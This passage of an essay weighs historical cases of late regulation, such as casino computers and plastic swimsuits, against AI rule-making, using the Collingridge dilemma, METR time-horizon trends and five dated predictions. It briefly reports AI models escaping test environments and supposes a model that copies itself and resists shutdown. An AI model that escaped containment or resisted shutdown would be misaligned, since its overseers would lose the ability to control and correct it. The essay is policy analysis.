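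The complaint about burden is more persuasive for the high-risk rules, which apply to thousands of ordinary businesses, than for the reporting duties, which apply to a few very rich companies that already keep records of their tests. An incident report costs such a company little. An annual audit costs more, but it can find a badly sealed test environment before a model gets out, whereas companies file incident reports only afterwards.

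## How far do the older cases predict the response to AI?

The older cases suggest an argument by analogy:

1. Rule-makers wrote rules about machine advantages only after those advantages had done visible harm.
2. AI capabilities also appear before any rule covers them.
3. The people who make rules about AI have incentives like those of the earlier rule-makers.
4. Rules about AI will therefore also follow visible harm.

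All three premises are partly true, and their exceptions change what the argument predicts.

### Did rules follow harm?

In the older cases, rule-makers responded more reliably to organised complaints than to harm. Nevada acted on little evidence of harm when its casinos asked, while regulators have not banned the speed race in share trading, even though its cost is much better documented. The famous cases are also a biased sample, because a rule that prevents harm rarely becomes famous.

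Some rule-makers outside these four histories acted before any harm occurred. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a case from the early 1970s. Biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some experts feared that a modified organism might escape and spread. Scientists paused the research, assessed the danger and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The US government later suspended funding for experiments that made lethal flu viruses spread more easily among mammals.

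Parson thinks such early control was possible because public agencies paid for much of the research and the biologists were a small, closely connected group. He admits the good outcome may also have been luck. Similarly, only a few companies build the most powerful AI models, but a government cannot stop those companies by withholding grants.

### Do AI capabilities appear before the rules?

Nudification tools and escaped agents both fit this premise. But *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that AI, unlike space travel or the early internet, mostly speeds up and changes activities that authorities already oversee. The Grok scandal only partly supports this view, because older laws covered the platform X but not the standalone apps.

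The premise is therefore true of rules that name a capability, but less true of general duties. In 1977 nobody in Nevada had a duty to look for new gambling computers and report them. The largest AI developers now have roughly similar duties in the EU and California, so some law will already be in force when the next capability arrives.

### Are the incentives similar?

Stock exchanges sold faster access to their markets, and swimming's federation, FINA, took money from a swimsuit maker. Governments don't usually have such a direct conflict of interest over AI, but they do compete with one another. Allenby (2011) argues that societies that block a technology will, other things being equal, eventually be dominated by those that embrace it. His example is Prussia, which used railways to bring 197,000 men and 55,000 horses to the front in 1866 and defeated Austria. A government that sees AI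 this way has a stronger reason to hold back from restricting it than FINA had with swimsuits, because no rival federation could have overtaken FINA by allowing faster suits.

However, nudification tools had few respectable defenders, so they were politically easy to ban, as blackjack computers had been. Incentives vary more between AI capabilities than the premise allows. The older cases support a narrower conclusion than the original argument: a rule that names an AI capability will usually come only after an incident and a complaint that legislators want to answer, and it will take longer if the capability is valuable to governments or large companies.

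### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, gave a general reason to expect late rules. Nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its life, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is often too deeply embedded to control easily. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his statement that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

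Swimming fits this well. In 1999 FINA could easily have refused the Fastskin, but it could not have known that plastic suits would follow. By 2009 it knew what the suits did, and manufacturers had stocks to sell. The casino computers fit only the first half, because delay makes a technology harder to control only if people come to depend on it. Nevada waited eight years after the Lake Tahoe detentions and then banned the devices without difficulty, since no industry or large group of voters depended on them.

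Early knowledge about AI is poor even among specialists. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes guessing on 14 January that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best measured result at the time was about five hours. Seven weeks later a newer model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66, and she thought her forecast was much too low. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, so her original guess may have been reasonable. A legislator who wanted to regulate by capability would have had trouble choosing an estimate.

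*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma: keep rules flexible, or try to predict early how people will use a technology and which rules they would accept. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could change as evidence came in, and did not rely on better prediction.

Parson thinks the dilemma is real but that experience since 1980 has refuted its most pessimistic version. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, but the controls did catch up. He adds that late control works only if the damage is not sudden or irreversible.

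He also found that a new way of causing harm predicts delay better than a new technology does. Nudification tools are a new means of committing a familiar abuse, which may help explain why legislators agreed so quickly after the Grok scandal. A model that copied itself and resisted shutdown would be a less familiar danger, and experts would probably argue for longer about whether it was real. Parson lists AI among "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many different activities and a rule can easily restrict the wrong one. For example, researchers easily got around clumsy bans on cloning.

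### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for when "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (told to ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) divides the problem in two: many laws are based on the assumption that technology and knowledge will stand still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower.

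One of Marchant's examples is a US clean air law from 1990, in which Congress based states' requirements on how far they exceeded the existing ozone limit. The same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the scale of requirements no longer made sense, and years of litigation and revision followed. California's AI law, whose main duties depend on a revenue threshold, could become outdated in a similar way if small companies learn to build very powerful models.

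Adam Thierer, a critic of pre-emptive regulation, calls Collingridge's dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem", according to the encyclopedia entry *Collingridge dilemma*. The two problems overlap but need different solutions. If a parliament could pass a law in a week, it would solve the pacing problem but still might not know what to forbid.

Slow procedure explains little of the delay in the older cases. Nevada's bill became law in three weeks, and FINA's Bureau approved the Fastskin within days of seeing it. Most of the delay came before anyone with influence asked for a rule. Slow procedure may matter more for the EU, whose AI Act took over three years to pass.

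Marchant's remedies include laws that expire unless legislators renew them, compulsory reviews, and "soft law" (guidelines and codes that no court directly enforces). Governments and companies can write soft law quickly, but it is often weak. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI, and about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that their commitments were met, according to Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021). Soft law worked better when somebody enforced it indirectly, as leading scientific journals do when they refuse stem cell papers whose authors ignored agreed standards.

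### Can a late rule be a better rule?

People who favour waiting argue that delay gives rule-makers time to learn. They say courts could handle disputes about contracts and injuries while a technology develops, and regulators could examine it when somebody is ready to sell it. Andrew Askland sets out this case in his introduction to the 2011 book, then rejects it. He objects mainly that the technology may be "locked in" by then, with other systems built around it. Marchant partly agrees with the case for waiting, saying that legislators often pass binding laws before they understand a subject or agree about it.

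FINA's move from an unworkable test for trapped air to a textile rule gives some support for waiting, but waiting makes most sense when somebody has a duty to collect evidence in the meantime. Nevada seems to have gathered little evidence about blackjack computers between 1979 and 1985, while Britain's financial regulator obtained the data that let economists measure the speed race among traders.

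Marchant recalls people insisting around 2006 that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. In 2021 the United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology. He presents this as a warning about slow legislatures, though a supporter of waiting could conclude that the law was unnecessary.

### Six doublings

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI models by their "time horizon", the length of task, in time taken by a human expert, at which a model should succeed half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

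Speedo launched the LZR suit on 12 February 2008 and FINA's ban took effect on 1 January 2010, 22.6 months later. At METR's rate, that period would contain

22.6 / 3.6 ≈ 6.3 doublings,

and 2^6.3 is nearly 80. If the best model could do one-hour tasks when a rule-maker first took notice, its successors could do tasks of nearly 80 hours, or two working weeks, by the time a rule arrived. The 11 months between the Grok scandal and the nudification ban would contain about three doublings, or an eightfold increase.

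The result depends on the trend continuing. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's treatment of human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Even a 10% error would mean that the increase over 22.6 months could be anywhere from about 50-fold to 125-fold. If the doubling time were seven months, closer to the average from 2019 to 2025, the increase would be only about ninefold. The calculation is also unreliable over longer delays. Nevada's eight years would contain 27 doublings, which would turn today's 27-hour time horizon into one of more than 400,000 years.

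Task length is also not a measure of harm. In 2019, DeepNude humiliated people without doing a long task, while a model that can complete a two-week programming task may cause no harm. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster recent progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

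Even within software, doubling a task's length does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Real work may be harder still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those that models managed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

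By this calculation, a rule tied to what models can do today may be out of date when it takes effect. This is less likely for a rule that describes a harm, as the nudification ban does.

### Where the analogy is weakest

Casinos can search players and swimming officials can inspect suits beside the pool, but AI has no single venue where regulators could make such checks. Someone who downloads an AI model can run it where no regulator will see, much as correspondence chess players run engines at home.

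A blackjack computer had one use, so banning it destroyed little else of value. Many AI models are general-purpose tools, and the ability to find a flaw in a cryptographic scheme can help people repair the flaw as well as exploit it. Parson expects rule-makers to shift from controlling such technologies to controlling how people use them, which is harder to enforce and more likely to restrict people's freedom.

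A single federation governs swimming worldwide, whereas AI developers can work in many countries. A company could move somewhere more permissive, as Vlad Markov reportedly did with his roulette computer. But one jurisdiction can also learn from another, as Nevada did when it borrowed New Jersey's wording.

The difference that matters most is that some harm from AI may be permanent. Casinos can recover money, and swimmers have broken most of the plastic-suit records. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, or reliably erase an intimate image that has spread. Suppose that waiting a year for better evidence would save $50 million in needless compliance costs, but carries a 1% chance of an accident that an immediate rule would have prevented. Waiting is worthwhile only if the accident would cost less than

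$50 million / 0.01 = $5 billion.

No casino's losses to hidden computers came near that figure. Some of the AI accidents that worry legislators could exceed it, so a delay that was tolerable in Nevada might be reckless in regulating AI.

Developers also often learn of a capability before anyone else. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had unusual access and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers advance faster. That may be a good reason, but it means outsiders can only partly check METR's conclusions.

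### What could shorten the delay?

The EU's AI Office works all year, like New Jersey's casino commission and unlike Nevada's legislature, and it can ask questions without waiting for a new law. A permanent regulator can still leave a problem unsolved, as the SEC did with flash orders.

Reporting requirements should help officials learn sooner about capabilities that are kept secret, as the casino computers were, but officials still have to act on what they learn.

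Public attention has not consistently sped up bans. It did little to hurry Nevada after 1979, whereas the Grok scandal led to a ban in 11 months. But that scandal had many identifiable victims and came while a suitable bill was pending, and neither may be true next time.

### Five predictions

A dozen older cases are too few to yield calculated odds, so the percentages below are rough judgements as of December 2026.

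1. **If the EU adds another practice to the AI Act's banned list by the end of 2030, journalists will already have reported people suffering harm from it (85%).** Nudification followed this pattern, and most of the older bans followed losses or distorted results. The prediction fails if legislators ban a practice with no reported victims, as the biologists' early pause shows they could.

2. **At the end of 2027, no law in force in the EU or any US state will expressly require developers to keep models from leaving a test environment (70%).** That would be 17 months after OpenAI's disclosure. FINA took 23 months to ban plastic suits, and the EU took at least two and a half years from official notice to ban nudification tools. The fastest older rules dealt with equipment that officials could see or measure. A legislature with a suitable bill already open could prove this prediction wrong.

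3. **By the end of 2028, no government will have fined or convicted OpenAI or Anthropic over the escapes disclosed in July 2026 (65%).** Older offences failed against the players at Lake Tahoe and the Ritz, and the AI Act's research exemption gives the companies a serious defence. Confidence is lower here because the European Commission has much wider powers than the Nevada police had and appears to be preparing formal investigations.

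4. **In October 2027, the ten most popular nudification sites will still receive at least 1.5 million visits from the EU (75%).** That is about a quarter of the figure for October 2026. Players replaced the computers that casinos confiscated, and developers replaced DeepNude after its creators withdrew it. The prediction could fail if app stores, search engines and payment companies cut the sites off.

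5. **By the end of 2028, California, New York or Illinois will have amended its law on frontier AI developers (85%).** A federal law that overrides the state laws would not count. Here the older cases are a poor guide, because Nevada left the main wording of its device law alone for 26 years. The EU, however, amended its AI Act within two years of its entry into force, and legislators are still arguing about how much to demand of developers.
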